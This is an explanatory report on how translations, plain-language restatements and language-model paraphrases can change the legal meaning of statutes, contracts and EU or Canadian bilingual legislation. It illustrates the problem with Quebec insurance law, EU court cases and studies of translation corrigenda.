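# Preserving legal meaning when language models paraphrase or translate authoritative texts

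## What does it mean to restate a law without changing it?

Restating a law means putting its content into other words, whether in another language, in plainer language or at shorter length. Translators, drafters and civil servants did this work long before computers. The European Union publishes its legislation in 24 languages, Canada enacts its federal statutes in two, and tax offices and insurers print guides for people who will never read the statute or the policy. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now translate judgments, simplify contracts and explain statutes in seconds for anyone who asks, and these readers may never see the original.

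Restating a law is delicate because its wording has legal effects. Stefaniak, in *Terminology management and terminology quality assurance*, an account of translation at the European Commission, observes that legislators use language to do things as well as to report them, so a translation error can have serious consequences for people and businesses. For example, "must" in a statute creates a duty, and replacing it with "may" removes that duty even though the sentence reads just as well.

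To restate a law without changing it is to reword it so that every case still has the same outcome. In this report, an *authoritative text* is the binding wording of an enacted law, a judgment or a signed contract. A *restatement* is any new wording of an authoritative text, whether a translation, paraphrase, simplification or summary. *Legal meaning* is what a text requires, permits or forbids, for whom and when, as shown by the outcomes it gives in particular cases. *Meaning drift* is a difference in legal meaning between an authoritative text and its restatement.

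Outcomes belong in the definition because the words alone often leave a case open. Under Quebec's *Automobile Insurance Act* (1977), a public insurer, the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec, compensates people injured in automobile accidents, regardless of fault. The Act excludes injury from a person's own action "in connection with the maintenance, repair, alteration or improvement" of an automobile. *Is an Injury Sustained While Clearing Snow off a Vehicle*, by the law firm Langlois, recounts the case of Laval Blackburn, who fell on a patch of ice while clearing snow from his vehicle. The Société refused his claim because it considered clearing snow to be maintenance. The Quebec Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that nobody can safely use a car without first clearing it, so clearing snow is part of using the car. The court read maintenance as a one-time or periodic action with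 a lasting effect.

A plain-language leaflet that listed snow clearing among the exclusions would have matched the insurer's reading but misled readers about the law as the court interpreted it. In *JUDGEBERT*, a Université Laval study that includes a rating scale for legal meaning, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) concede that the only complete test of a rewording would be to argue it before a tribunal.

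### Why legal synonyms are risky

Writers often vary their words for style, replacing a repeated "car" with "vehicle". Legislative drafters learn not to do this, because lawyers tend to read a new term as referring to something different. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the drafting manual of the EU institutions, instructs drafters to use the same term for the same concept, even where the style suffers, and a different term for a different concept.

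Replacing a legal term with a quasi-synonym can change what a law means. Biel's *Variation of legal terms in monolingual and multilingual contexts* cites the international standard ISO 704, under which true synonyms are interchangeable in all contexts, while quasi-synonyms represent almost identical concepts and are interchangeable only in some contexts.

In conversation, "automobile" and "vehicle" mean the same thing. In Quebec law, as Beauchemin and colleagues explain, an automobile moves by mechanical force and a vehicle by mechanical or human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. Section 1 of the Automobile Insurance Act makes a similar distinction, defining an automobile as "any vehicle propelled by any power other than muscular force" and adapted for public highways but not for rails. The section doesn't define "vehicle", but uses it for the wider class that includes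 automobiles.

A Quebec tax bulletin from Publications du Québec uses the "muscular force" wording to identify the motor vehicles that need an insurance policy approved by the province's financial regulator. The same wording limits what the compensation scheme covers. If a leaflet replaced the Act's "automobile" with "vehicle", a pedestrian knocked down by a cyclist would conclude that the Société owed compensation, even though no "accident" had occurred under the Act.

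Quebec law also uses the term "road vehicle", which covers yet another set of vehicles. Section 4 of the Highway Safety Code, as quoted in another bulletin from Publications du Québec, defines a road vehicle as a motor vehicle that can be driven on a highway. The definition excludes vehicles that run only on rails, power-assisted bicycles and electric wheelchairs. Trailers also count as road vehicles. A thesaurus would list these three terms as synonyms.

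Replacing a legal term with a broader one can change a law's meaning even when the replacement is used consistently. Beauchemin and colleagues instructed raters to mark a consistency error where a simplification alternated between "automobile" and "vehicle", but not where it used "vehicle" throughout. That rule is sensible for judging consistency, but "vehicle" can include bicycles and "automobile" does not, so a consistent restatement can still be wrong wherever the law might be applied to a bicycle.

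Translators have even less room, because the other language may have only a near-synonym. Hansen-Lohrey's *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* gives the example of "public order", which appears in several international instruments and has different meanings in English, French and Arabic. The French legal concept of *faute* has no direct equivalent in English or German law, so the European Union guide advises drafters to use the French words for "illegality" or "breach" instead.

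### An insurance clause and its paraphrase

The following clause is invented. It contains a duty, a deadline and an exception.

> The insured must notify the insurer in writing of any theft within 30 days of discovering it. If the insured fails to do so, the insurer may refuse the claim, unless serious illness prevented the insured from giving notice in time.

A customer leaflet might put it like this:

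> You must tell us in writing about any theft within 30 days after it happens. If you miss this deadline, we may refuse your claim.

The paraphrase is shorter and friendlier, and it keeps most of the law, including the duty, the written form, the number 30 and the insurer's right to refuse. But the 30 days now run from the theft instead of its discovery, and the exception for illness is gone.

The two texts give the same result for a customer who notices a theft at once and writes within the week. They differ for a traveller who comes home on 10 April, finds that a burglar broke in on 1 March, and writes on 20 April. The notice arrives on the tenth day under the policy, which is in time, but on the fiftieth day under the leaflet, which is too late. The texts also differ for a customer who discovers a theft on 1 March, falls seriously ill the next day and cannot write until 16 April. That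 notice is late under both texts, but the insurer may refuse the claim only under the leaflet.

The policy still binds, so the insurer cannot reject a claim from either customer as late. But the leaflet still harms a customer who reads it, concludes that the deadline has passed and never files. If the leaflet had instead said 60 days when the policy said 30, customers would have filed too late and lost claims they could have won. In *LexFlip*, a study of how well programs detect such changes, Baral (2026) says that dropping a qualifier from a news summary leaves the reader mildly misinformed, while dropping one from an insurance clause may leave the reader uninsured.

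Real provisions are structured the same way. Under section 11 of the Automobile Insurance Act, a victim has three years to claim, counted from the accident or from the time the injury appears, and the Société may accept a later application from someone who had serious and valid reasons for the delay. Most people would summarize this as "You have three years from the accident to claim", which repeats both of the leaflet's mistakes by leaving out the alternative starting point and the exception for late applications.

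### Kinds of drift, by legal effect

Baral sorts such changes by legal effect, which is more useful to anyone who has to act on the text than sorting them by grammar, such as a swapped verb or a missing clause. Baral made small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, and chose most of the edits to change who is bound, what is covered or how much. The edits affect duty and permission, the party, negation, amount, scope and time. A further group covers connectives such as "and" and shifts from one class of thing to another. The list below also includes lost exceptions and ambiguities resolved without notice.

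| What changes | Authoritative text | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty or permission | The insured must notify the insurer. | The insured may notify the insurer. |
| Who is bound | The insurer must pay for the valuation. | The insured must pay for the valuation. |
| Negation | The policy does not cover floods. | The policy covers floods. |
| Amount | The insured bears the first $200 of any loss. | The insured bears the first $2,000 of any loss. |
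| Scope | The policy covers all outbuildings. | The policy covers some outbuildings. |
| Time limit | Notice is due within 30 days of discovering the theft. | Notice is due within 30 days of the theft. |
| "And" or "or" | Send a receipt and a photograph. | Send a receipt or a photograph. |
| Lost exception | The insurer may refuse a late claim, unless illness caused the delay. | The insurer may refuse a late claim. |
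| Defined term replaced | The policy covers damage by an automobile. | The policy covers damage by a vehicle. |
| Ambiguity silently resolved | The levy funds public parks and hospitals. | The levy funds public parks and public hospitals. |

Some rows involve edits that change the law more reliably than others. Turning "must" into "may" nearly always changes it, but replacing "and" with "or" might not. For example, a club that admits "members and guests" admits the same people as one that admits "members or guests". Baral therefore reports connectives and class shifts separately from the six families whose effect is unambiguous.

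Language models make these mistakes. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to have models turn legal text into logical rules. The law permitted closing a complaint if the consumer consented, but one output made closing it an obligation. Other outputs joined conditions with "and" where the law had "or". The first error came from an early version of the instructions and did not recur with later ones, so careful prompting evidently matters.

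The change in the last row of the table is the hardest to catch because the restatement is clearer than its source and looks like an improvement. The parks and hospitals example comes from the European Union guide, which recommends the second wording. Drafters can choose it because they can find out whether the legislature meant to include private hospitals. A translator who chooses it has decided a legal question without authority and without telling anyone. According to the guide, translators should report the ambiguity to the author, and the best solution is often to change the original. Someone simplifying a statute already in force has no author to ask, and would do better to keep the ambiguity or point it out.

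### How a language model produces a restatement

Engineers train a language model on enormous amounts of text to predict which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. When a user asks for a plain version of a clause, the model starts from the clause and the request, generates a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, describes the result as the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer. Many current models can draft and check their work before they answer, but the check also relies on prediction. Unless someone asks for it, no step applies the old and new wording to the same set of cases. "Within 30 days after it happens" is an ordinary way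 to finish a sentence about theft, so it could displace a more unusual phrase.

Accuracy also depends on whether the model has the authoritative text. If the policy is in the prompt, the model can carry over its numbers and conditions. If the prompt is only "how long do I have to report a theft?", a model without a search tool must rely on what its training data contained about policies in general. The same guidance cautions that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that the law they present is often based heavily on American and historic law.

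### Which text wins

The harm drift can do depends partly on the legal status of the restatement. A chatbot answer has the lowest status. It has no legal force, and the authoritative text prevails over it in every conflict, but this does not protect a reader who is unaware of the conflict. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, chatbots may be the only source of advice some litigants without a lawyer receive, and these litigants rarely have the skills to verify the answers.

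The next level up is an explanatory summary, which has a named publisher who can correct it, although the statute still prevails. *Road Vehicle*, a summary from Quebec's tax agency, Revenu Québec, defines the term as a motorized vehicle usable on roads that "must be registered under the Highway Safety Code". Section 4 of the Code, as the tax bulletin quotes it, does not include the registration condition. The addition can change an outcome only if the Code exempts some otherwise qualifying vehicle from registration, and a reader can't tell from the summary whether it does.

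A *convenience translation* is published for information only and has no legal force. English translations of Swiss federal law are convenience translations, and the English text of the Swiss Confederation's *Ordinance on the Federal Administration Language Services* (2012) opens with a notice saying so. Even a government office can produce a translation that isn't legally binding, since the ordinance assigns the translation of selected legislation to the Federal Chancellery's English unit. If the translation conflicts with the text in the official language, the official text prevails. CAIM, a research centre at the University of Bern, notes in its English documents that the German original always prevails in a dispute over interpretation. The Los Angeles County Auditor-Controller's *Language Translation* notice, which covers automated translation of a website, likewise identifies the English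 version as the official text.

Official translations rank higher, because a law or treaty provides for them and names who is to make them. The treaty clause in IPPT's *Article 18* is typical. It establishes the treaty in six languages, "all texts being equally authentic", and has the Director General establish "official texts" in other languages after consulting the interested governments. Somssich (2012) explains in *Language and translation* that an authentic text is one in a language in which the treaty is binding. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make and read treaties, a version in any other language is authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. Otherwise, the authentic texts prevail over an official translation.

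*Equally authentic versions* are at the top. These are language versions of one law that are all binding, and none ranks above the others. All 24 versions of an EU act have this status. They form a single legal instrument, and lawyers presume that they have the same meaning and effects even though, as Stefaniak notes, 23 of the 24 are translations. A translator's mistake therefore becomes part of the law. If versions conflict, none prevails unless the parties to a treaty have agreed beforehand that one will. Judges have to reconcile the versions, and EU and Canadian courts have each developed their own methods for doing so. For treaties, if the ordinary rules of interpretation do not remove the difference, the Vienna Convention prescribes the meaning that best reconciles the texts in view of the treaty's object and purpose.

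Tribunals can disagree about what a treaty requires when its authoritative texts seem to conflict. An investment treaty between Turkey and Turkmenistan has equally authoritative English and Russian texts, which seemed to differ on whether an investor had to go to the local courts before starting an international arbitration. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, three tribunals, none with a Russian-speaking member, reached three different conclusions about whether that step was required or optional.

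## How does EU law cope when its language versions disagree?

Regulation No 1 of 1958 lists the official languages of what is now the European Union, which numbered four at first and have numbered 24 since 2013. It requires the institutions to use all of them when drafting regulations and other acts of general application, and when publishing the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette. *Corrigenda of EU Legislative Acts as an Indicator of Quality Assurance Failures* (Biel and Pytel, 2021) explains that, in practice, officials usually write the base text in English and translators produce the rest. Which version came first doesn't matter legally, because all the versions are equally authentic.

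Unlike EU legislation, each EU judgment has one language version that prevails if the versions conflict. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multilingualism Policy*, judges in principle draft in French, translators put the judgment into the language of the case, and this translation prevails.

### How the Court reads many texts as one law

The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what EU law means. Most of the cases in which it compares language versions come from national judges, who can pause proceedings, ask the Court how to interpret a provision, and then apply the answer. No EU provision prescribes how to interpret EU law, so the Court has developed its method case by case.

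The Court of Justice begins by comparing the language versions. In *Stauder* (1969), when there were four, it held that the need for uniform application made it impossible to read one version in isolation, and that judges had to look for the author's real intention and aim in the light of all four. In *CILFIT* (1982), when there were seven, it held that interpreting a provision "involves a comparison of the different language versions".

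One language version of an EU provision cannot be the sole basis for interpreting it, nor can it override the others. Van der Jeught (2026) quotes this rule from *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021) in *The duty to compare language versions of EU law*. The Court of Justice added that national courts of last instance need not examine every version, but must bear in mind the divergences they know of, especially those that the parties have pointed out and that have been verified. A version also gets no priority for being written first. Paluszek, in *The Equal Authenticity of Official Language Versions of European Legislation*, notes that the Court has even consulted versions that did not exist when the legislature passed the act.

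If the versions still differ, the judges consider the law's purpose and how the provision fits with the rest of it. Bajčić cites *Bouchereau* (1977) for the Court's refusal to base legal consequences on terminology alone. The Court also says that reading a law by its purpose must not deprive clear and precise wording of all effect. This limit is hard to apply when two versions are both clear but contradict each other, because the Court cannot follow both.

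The Court sometimes also relies on the meaning shared by most language versions. Prieto Ramos and Morales (2025), in *Interlinguistic Concordance in International Adjudication*, studied 179 judgments that dealt with a divergence and found that the Court did this in 44. Advocate General Sharpston, one of the advisers who give the Court a public opinion before it rules, has described the practice more cautiously, saying that the Court prefers the majority meaning when it also matches the law's objectives.

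The caution is justified because the language versions are not independent of one another. In one tax case the Court traced the word "customer" to a mistake in the English text of a VAT directive. Later translators had worked from the English and copied the mistake into their own languages, so a simple count of versions would have counted the same mistake many times.

### Endendijk: a rope, a chain and 25 calves

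In 2005 Dutch prosecutors charged Dirk Endendijk, a farmer, with tethering 25 calves. Dutch law followed an EU directive on the protection of calves, which banned tethering calves, except those housed in groups while they were being fed milk. The directive's annex also required tethers to be long enough to let the animals move and not to injure them. The language versions differed in this passage.

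| Version | Word in the annex | Literal meaning | Includes a rope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | tether | tether | Yes |
| German | Anbindevorrichtung | tying device | Yes |
| French | attache | fastening | Yes |
| Italian | attacco | fastening | Yes |
| Dutch | ketting | chain | No |

Endendijk had used rope. If tethering meant using a chain, as the Dutch wording suggested, he had not tethered anything. The Dutch judge asked the Court of Justice whether tethering required a chain.

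Following its usual method, the Court compared the Dutch version with others, which all used a general term, rather than deciding on the Dutch alone. It then looked at the directive's purpose and concluded that a restriction to chains would defeat that purpose, since a calf tied by any means is tethered. Endendijk could not rely on the milk-feeding exception either, because his calves lived in individual pens.

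The case went back to the court in Zutphen, which found Endendijk guilty in October 2008. The prosecutor asked for a fine of €250 or five days in prison. The judge imposed no penalty, reasoning that Endendijk was a conscientious farmer and that his case had helped to clarify the law.

The institutions did not correct the Dutch text until January 2015, almost seven years after the Court's ruling. In the meantime, a leaflet telling Dutch farmers that the rule concerned chains would have misstated the law, even though it matched the Dutch text. Checking a restatement against only one language version of an EU act therefore can't fully establish that the restatement is correct.

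### How often versions diverge, and how many the Court compares

Prieto Ramos and Morales searched the Court's database for judgments that openly compare language versions. They found 246 among the 7,117 judgments from 2013 to 2020, or about 3.5%. In 179 of these the Court dealt with a divergence, and in 160 (2.25% of all the judgments) the researchers found signs that the divergence came from translation rather than from an unavoidable difference between languages or legal systems. The Court acknowledged a translation problem in only 12 of the 160. The researchers inferred it in the other 148, typically because one version differed from the rest.

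This figure counts a divergence only if somebody litigates and the judges then mention it, so it does not measure how many EU laws contain translation errors. Many people affected by a faulty version will never learn that other versions differ.

Of the 160 translation problems, 98 were inaccuracies or differences of nuance. Another 21 involved the wrong term, 15 an unjustified addition and 12 an omission, while five reversed the meaning. A difference of nuance can still decide a case. EU law requires applicants for long-term resident status to show that they can support themselves. The English, French, Spanish and Italian versions refer to "resources", which could include money from a relative. The Dutch and German versions use words closer to "income", which would tend to exclude such money.

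The Court's comparisons are often limited. Only 26 of the 246 judgments refer to all 24 languages, usually with a stock phrase such as "not identically worded in all language versions". More than half name one to six languages, and 37 name none in particular. French appears in 155 judgments, English in 145 and German in 132, but Croatian appears in only four and Maltese in three. Irish appears in none, largely because a derogation excused the institutions from translating most legislation into it until 2022.

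Paluszek explains why comparing only some language versions is a problem even for judges who interpret a law by its purpose. They are supposed to choose the reading that best fits that purpose, and a version they did not consult might fit it better. A majority among the versions also means little if the judges have not checked them all. When there were eleven languages, Advocate General Jacobs said that national courts could hardly be expected to consult every version, since the Court of Justice itself rarely seemed to do so.

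To test the Court's practice, Paluszek searched for judgments containing the Polish phrase for "language version", which produced 96, then added nine that scholars often discuss and discarded 25 that concerned other matters, leaving 80. Paluszek counted a version as examined if the Court, a party or the Advocate General had mentioned it, and took "all versions" to mean every official language of the time. These rules are generous, since a judge who writes "all versions" may have looked closely at only a few. Paluszek put vague phrases such as "some versions" in a "no data" category.

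The figures from Prieto Ramos and Morales may also understate how much the Court compares language versions, because they show only the comparison that a reader of the judgments can verify. The Court employs *lawyer-linguists*, people trained in law who translate or check legal texts, and its judges may compare more versions than they name.

Comparing language versions is easier when there are fewer of them. Prieto Ramos and Morales also studied the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which works in English, French and Spanish. The Appellate Body compared versions in 38 of its 148 reports, and when it did, it nearly always looked at all three. Only nine of the reports dealt with an apparent divergence, and the researchers found no evidence that translation had caused any of these divergences.

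### What official corrections reveal about translation errors

Most errors never reach the Court. Some are corrected by a *corrigendum*, an official notice correcting an error in a published legal act, often in one language version only. In December 2024, the Council of the European Union circulated a corrigendum to the Czech version of the European Media Freedom Act (*Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, 2024). The Council classed the errors as obvious and gave member states eight days to comment. Errors of substance can require a new legal act, but the distinction between obvious and substantive errors is unclear, and corrigenda often change what a law means.

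Prieto Ramos (2020), in *Facing Translation Errors at International Organizations*, collected corrections (corrigenda) to French and Spanish translations from the EU, the United Nations and the WTO for 2005, 2010 and 2015. The number of EU corrigenda rose from 42 in 2005 to 150 in 2015, and the number of passages they corrected rose from 84 to 484. Across the three organizations, nearly three quarters of the corrigenda corrected only one passage each.

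Prieto Ramos then classified 388 corrections and rated how far each error had distorted the meaning. A score of 0 meant no effect, 1 a limited effect and 2 a serious one, such as a change to a key definition, condition or deadline. A second person checked the ratings. The average scores were as follows.

| Type of error | Average severity (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Opposite meaning | 2.00 |
| Unjustified omission | 1.92 |
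| Wrong proper name | 1.72 |
| Wrong figure | 1.71 |
| Wrong reference, such as an article number | 1.70 |
| Unjustified addition | 1.57 |
| Other inaccuracy of meaning | 1.48 |
| Wrong date | 1.45 |
| Wrong terminology | 1.30 |
| Spelling or typing error | 0.60 |
| Grammar or cohesion | 0.59 |

Wrong figures and article numbers, which look like clerical slips, scored higher than the wrong terminology that lawyers and translators worry about so much. Even a typing error can be serious. A French text gave a limit as 10 milliwatts per kilohertz instead of per megahertz, a thousandfold difference. A Spanish regulation had a minus sign in a formula instead of a multiplication sign.

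The averages probably overstate how dangerous small slips are in general, because officials seldom issue a corrigendum for a harmless typing error alone, and so most harmless errors are missing from the sample. Still, a reviewer checking a restatement who concentrates on difficult legal concepts and skims the numbers would miss some of the worst errors.

Biel and Pytel looked at Polish corrigenda to regulations that the European Parliament and the Council had adopted jointly. They found 10 from 2004 to 2006 and 82 from 2015 to 2017. Of the 82, 32 corrected only mistakes in the English text that the Polish translators had reproduced, 37 corrected only translation errors, and 13 corrected both.

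One of the English mistakes was in a regulation on insolvency. As published, it applied to proceedings opened "after 26 June 2017", and the corrigendum changed this to "from 26 June 2017". The correction affects only proceedings opened on 26 June itself, for which it decides which law governs the bankruptcy.

Many of the Polish translation errors were inconsistencies. In a regulation on the EU's agricultural markets, translators used four Polish expressions for "vine plantings". A beef regulation had two Polish words for "holding" and two for the "keeper" of an animal, although both were defined terms. The corrections could be inconsistent too. One corrigendum fixed the translation of "committee procedure" in only one of the ten places where it occurred.

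In 2016 there was about one Polish corrigendum for every five of these regulations adopted from 2014 to 2016. The European Commission aims for fewer than one in 200 for translations of its own acts. Biel and Pytel think the rise mainly reflects greater use of corrigenda rather than a collapse in translation quality. Governments had learned that they could request corrections, and requesting them had become easier. Time pressure also played a part. Many of the 2016 corrigenda corrected a batch of regulations, more than 600 pages in all, that the EU had published on a single day in December 2013.

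These studies cover three languages and a few years, so they can't establish an error rate for EU law as a whole. But they show that meaning drift gets past professional translators, revisers and lawyer-linguists in the texts the EU checks most strictly.

### May people trust the version in their own language?

The Court's method produces one law for the whole Union, but it can be hard on someone who has read only one version. *Beyond Multilingualism* (Schilling, 2010) compares the method with a standard developed by the European Court of Human Rights, which requires that a law be accessible and that people be able to foresee its effects. A farmer who reads the Dutch text and is then convicted based on the German and French ones could fairly say that the law met neither requirement.

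Schilling also acknowledges the case for uniform interpretation, treating it as a requirement of non-discrimination. If everyone could rely on their own language version, Dutch farmers could tie up calves with rope while German farmers could not. Szabados, in *The Role of Language in Legal Interpretation*, also questions how far interpretation by purpose can serve legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know their obligations. The Court conceded in *North Kerry Milk* (1977) that reconciling versions can conflict with legal certainty, because it may require departing from a text's natural meaning.

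Van der Jeught argues that the case law creates an implied duty to compare versions. The Court has never announced such a duty for private individuals. But if people cannot rely on any one version alone, anyone who wants to be sure of the law has to look at others.

The importer Heuschen & Schrouff made an error in a customs declaration for Vietnamese rice paper because the Dutch version of an EU regulation differed from the others. The Dutch authorities fined the company, although they had long applied the faulty version themselves. A court in Amsterdam compared the Dutch text with the English, French, German and Finnish ones and cancelled the fine, reasoning that it would be unfair to make Dutch taxpayers look up customs rules in foreign languages. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2008, and the fine stood. The Court read the provision in line with the other versions and found the company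 manifestly negligent because an experienced importer should have made enquiries.

#### When no official version exists

A trader is better off if the official text in their language is missing. Skoma-Lux, a Czech wine importer, was accused of misclassifying a red wine for customs on several dates between March and May 2004. The Czech Republic joined the EU on 1 May that year, but the customs regulation did not appear in the Czech edition of the Official Journal until 27 August. The customs authorities argued that the Czech finance ministry had published a Czech text electronically and that an established international trader knew the rules anyway.

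The Court of Justice held in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 11 December 2007* that an EU regulation could not be enforced against individuals before its official publication in Czech, because only proper publication guarantees that people can learn the exact extent of their obligations. Earlier enforcement would also have made individuals bear the consequences of the EU's failure to publish on time, and treated them worse than people in the older member states. It made no difference whether Skoma-Lux, the company in the case, actually knew the rules.

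The Court of Justice applied this even to an online text that later proves to match the published one, so even an accurate unofficial translation can't impose obligations. Johnston reports in *Breach of EU law not published in Czech cannot be punished* that a spokesperson for the Czech Supreme Administrative Court said the ruling could affect dozens of cases.

#### When the correction comes years later

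The Court went further in protecting readers on 9 October 2025, in the joined cases of two Romanian companies, On Air Media and Different Media. Romania had set up a scheme to help businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Commission approved it on condition that no money went to companies that were already "in difficulty" at the end of 2019, as defined in a 2014 EU regulation.

One of the tests in that definition exempted small and medium-sized companies that had existed for "less than three years". The Romanian version said "at least three years", so it exempted established companies instead of young ones. On Air Media and Different Media, which were 13 and 18 years old, qualified under the Romanian text, and each received about €1,945. The Commission corrected the Romanian version in March 2021, and Romania demanded the money back in 2022.

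The Court held that the correction applied retroactively, from the day the original regulation entered into force. Otherwise two clear and incompatible versions of the same law would have been valid for more than six years. But it held that Romania could not recover the aid, because the companies had legitimately relied on the conduct of the Romanian authorities, on the Commission's approval of the scheme and on the published text. The companies could not be criticized for failing to check other versions, because nothing in the Romanian wording "gave rise to any difficulty of interpretation". Both conclusions were in line with the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2025).

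#### Can these rulings be reconciled?

One could reconcile the cases by requiring readers to compare versions only when they have reason to doubt their own. Van der Jeught doubts that this explains the outcomes, since the Dutch texts in *Endendijk* and *Heuschen & Schrouff* also looked clear. But a careful reader of the Romanian regulation might have wondered why it was more generous to companies with a long history of trouble than to new ones.

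The legal scholar Michal Bobek had considered a similar test in 2009, asking whether a normally diligent reader would notice that something was wrong. He also saw its weakness, since a missing comma might alarm one reader when another would never notice it.

The Romanian companies did have a formal decision granting them aid under a Commission-approved scheme, while Heuschen & Schrouff could point only to the Dutch authorities' usual practice. But Heuschen & Schrouff also faced a fine, whereas the Romanian companies stood to lose only money to which they had never been entitled. If legal certainty protects companies from having to repay a subsidy, it is hard to see why it should not also protect them from a fine.

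Van der Jeught proposes dividing the work between the Court of Justice and national judges. The Court would go on giving each law a single meaning, people would have no duty to compare versions, and national judges would protect those who had relied on a faulty text in good faith. The Zutphen court did roughly this when it convicted Endendijk but imposed no penalty. But a conviction is still a burden, and *Heuschen & Schrouff* suggests that national judges may not always be free to be so lenient.

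The proposal works best when the state is the other party, because the state can afford to waive a fine or write off a subsidy. It helps less in a dispute between two businesses that have each relied on a different language version of the same regulation, because a judge can protect one only at the other's expense.

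## How do Canadian courts reconcile English and French versions?

Canadian judges face the same problem as the Court of Justice, but with two languages instead of 24. In the lecture *Conférence annuelle Michel-Bastarache*, Thorburn (2026), a judge of the Court of Appeal for Ontario, points out that having only two versions makes it harder to tell which one contains a mistake. When two versions conflict, there is no majority to compare them against, whereas in a European case 23 versions might agree against one. Canadian courts instead rely on the *shared meaning rule*, under which they first look for the meaning common to the English and French versions of a law.

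### Why both versions are law

Section 133 of the Constitution Act, 1867 requires Parliament and the Quebec legislature to print and publish their Acts in English and French, but it doesn't say that both versions are binding. Judges established that they are, according to McLaren's *Bilinguisme législatif*, a study of how Canada drafts and interprets bilingual laws. The Supreme Court of Canada treated the two versions of Quebec's civil code as equal in 1891, and those of federal statutes in 1935. In *Blaikie* (1979), it reasoned that a text becomes an Act only when a legislature enacts it, so a duty to publish Acts in two languages implies a duty to enact them in both. In a 1985 case about Manitoba, it added that a legislature can't enact a law in one language and file a translation later.

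Since 1982, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has also made the English and French versions of federal and New Brunswick laws equally authoritative. Requirements vary in other provinces. Ontario has bilingual statutes under an ordinary law, which protects them less than the constitution would, and British Columbia doesn't require them. These rules apply to legislation. A separate lawsuit concerns Supreme Court judgments that were never translated.

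The Civil Code of Québec shows how difficult it can be to give both versions equal authority. Translators with no legal training and no access to the drafters produced the English version, which McLaren describes as riddled with errors. In *Doré* (1997), the Supreme Court called this regrettable but refused to treat the English text as a mere translation. It then examined the legislature's intent and concluded that the English version contained a badly chosen word. Under equal authority, a court therefore cannot dismiss a version because it is a translation, but it can still find that version wrong.

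### From translation to co-drafting

Until the 1970s, federal drafters wrote bills in English and sent the finished text to translators, who had no recognized legal expertise and could not ask the drafters what an unclear phrase meant. A royal commission found in 1966 that French-speaking lawyers often could barely understand the French text. In New Brunswick, drafters were so reluctant to take translators' questions that translators often picked one of the possible meanings themselves.

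Louis-Philippe Pigeon, a Supreme Court judge who wrote about drafting, argued that whenever the French text settled an ambiguity in the English, the translator had legislated without the drafter's knowledge. He considered this a constitutional problem. Machine translation, including by the federal government's GCtranslate, can have the same weakness because the program usually works from a finished text without input from the drafter.

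The federal Department of Justice adopted *co-drafting* in 1978, after a highly critical report by the Commissioner of Official Languages, and New Brunswick followed in 1984. An English-speaking and a French-speaking drafter attend the same briefings, agree on a plan and write their versions side by side. Each can ask the other to change a sentence that causes problems in the other language. At the end, they compare the two texts with the help of jurilinguists, specialists in legal language.

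The method was meant to stop the French version from lagging behind the English, and to reveal ambiguities while there was still time to remove them. It also lets each version follow the conventions of its own language. For example, English drafters tend to list every case, while French drafters might use one general phrase.

Co-drafting hasn't eliminated differences between the two versions. In New Brunswick in the 1990s, drafters reported that departments gave their instructions almost entirely in English. Drawing on experience in the federal Department of Justice, Salembier explains in *Rethinking the Interpretation of Bilingual Legislation* that one of the two drafters is therefore usually working from instructions in a second language. Under time pressure, a drafter may also miss a late change by the other.

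Ontario still translates its bills rather than co-drafting them, but the translators work with the drafters, and their questions regularly lead to changes in the English. McLaren argues that this offers much the same benefits as co-drafting, and perhaps one more, because translating a sentence exposes ambiguities that a simple comparison would miss. Both methods, unlike the old one, still allow changes to the original.

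### The rule, step by step

The Supreme Court set out the current procedure in *R v Daoust* (2004), drawing on a textbook by the legal scholar Pierre-André Côté. It has three steps:

1. Read both versions of the provision and decide whether they differ.
2. If they differ, look for a meaning that both versions share.
3. Check that meaning against the ordinary rules of interpretation, including the law's purpose, context and history. If Parliament intended something else, the shared meaning gives way.

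The second step depends on how the versions differ. The examples below come from real cases.

| Situation | English version | French version | Presumed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat contradiction | Credit towards a sentence "shall be credited" | The inmate "peut bénéficier" (may benefit) from it | None |
| One ambiguous, one clear | "any instrument for house-breaking" | An instrument "pouvant servir" (that can serve) for house-breaking | The clear one |
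| One broad, one narrow | Property "disposed of" (transferred or destroyed) | Property "aliénés" (transferred) | The narrow one |

When the versions flatly contradict each other, the rule does not help, and the court relies on ordinary interpretation alone. In the prison case, *Zong* (1975), an inmate who had committed crimes on parole claimed credit he had earned earlier. As Salembier recounts, the English version entitled him to it, but under another statute such inmates forfeited it. The court followed the French version, which did not conflict with that statute.

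The house-breaking case, *Tupper* (1967), involved three people driving around at night with a crowbar, screwdrivers, gloves and nylon stockings. The English version could mean tools designed for house-breaking or tools merely capable of it. The French version could mean only the second, so the Supreme Court adopted that shared meaning, even though it was harsher for the accused.

The property case, *Compagnie Immobilière BCN* (1979), concerned a tax deduction. The shared meaning covered only property that the taxpayer had transferred, but the Supreme Court rejected it and allowed the deduction for destroyed property too. The French version of the Act had translated "disposed of" inconsistently, and the narrower reading would have worked against the law's purpose. Thorburn treats this as the leading example of a court setting aside the shared meaning at the third step.

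Deciding whether a version is clear can be difficult. In *Mac* (2002), the accused had machines that were suitable for forging credit cards but had not been altered for that purpose. The Criminal Code banned materials "adapted" for forgery. The Ontario Court of Appeal took "adapted" to mean "altered", since otherwise the ban might extend to a pen and paper. The Supreme Court overturned the decision in a few paragraphs because it held that the French "adaptés" could mean only "suitable". Salembier checked a bilingual dictionary and found that the French word could have either meaning.

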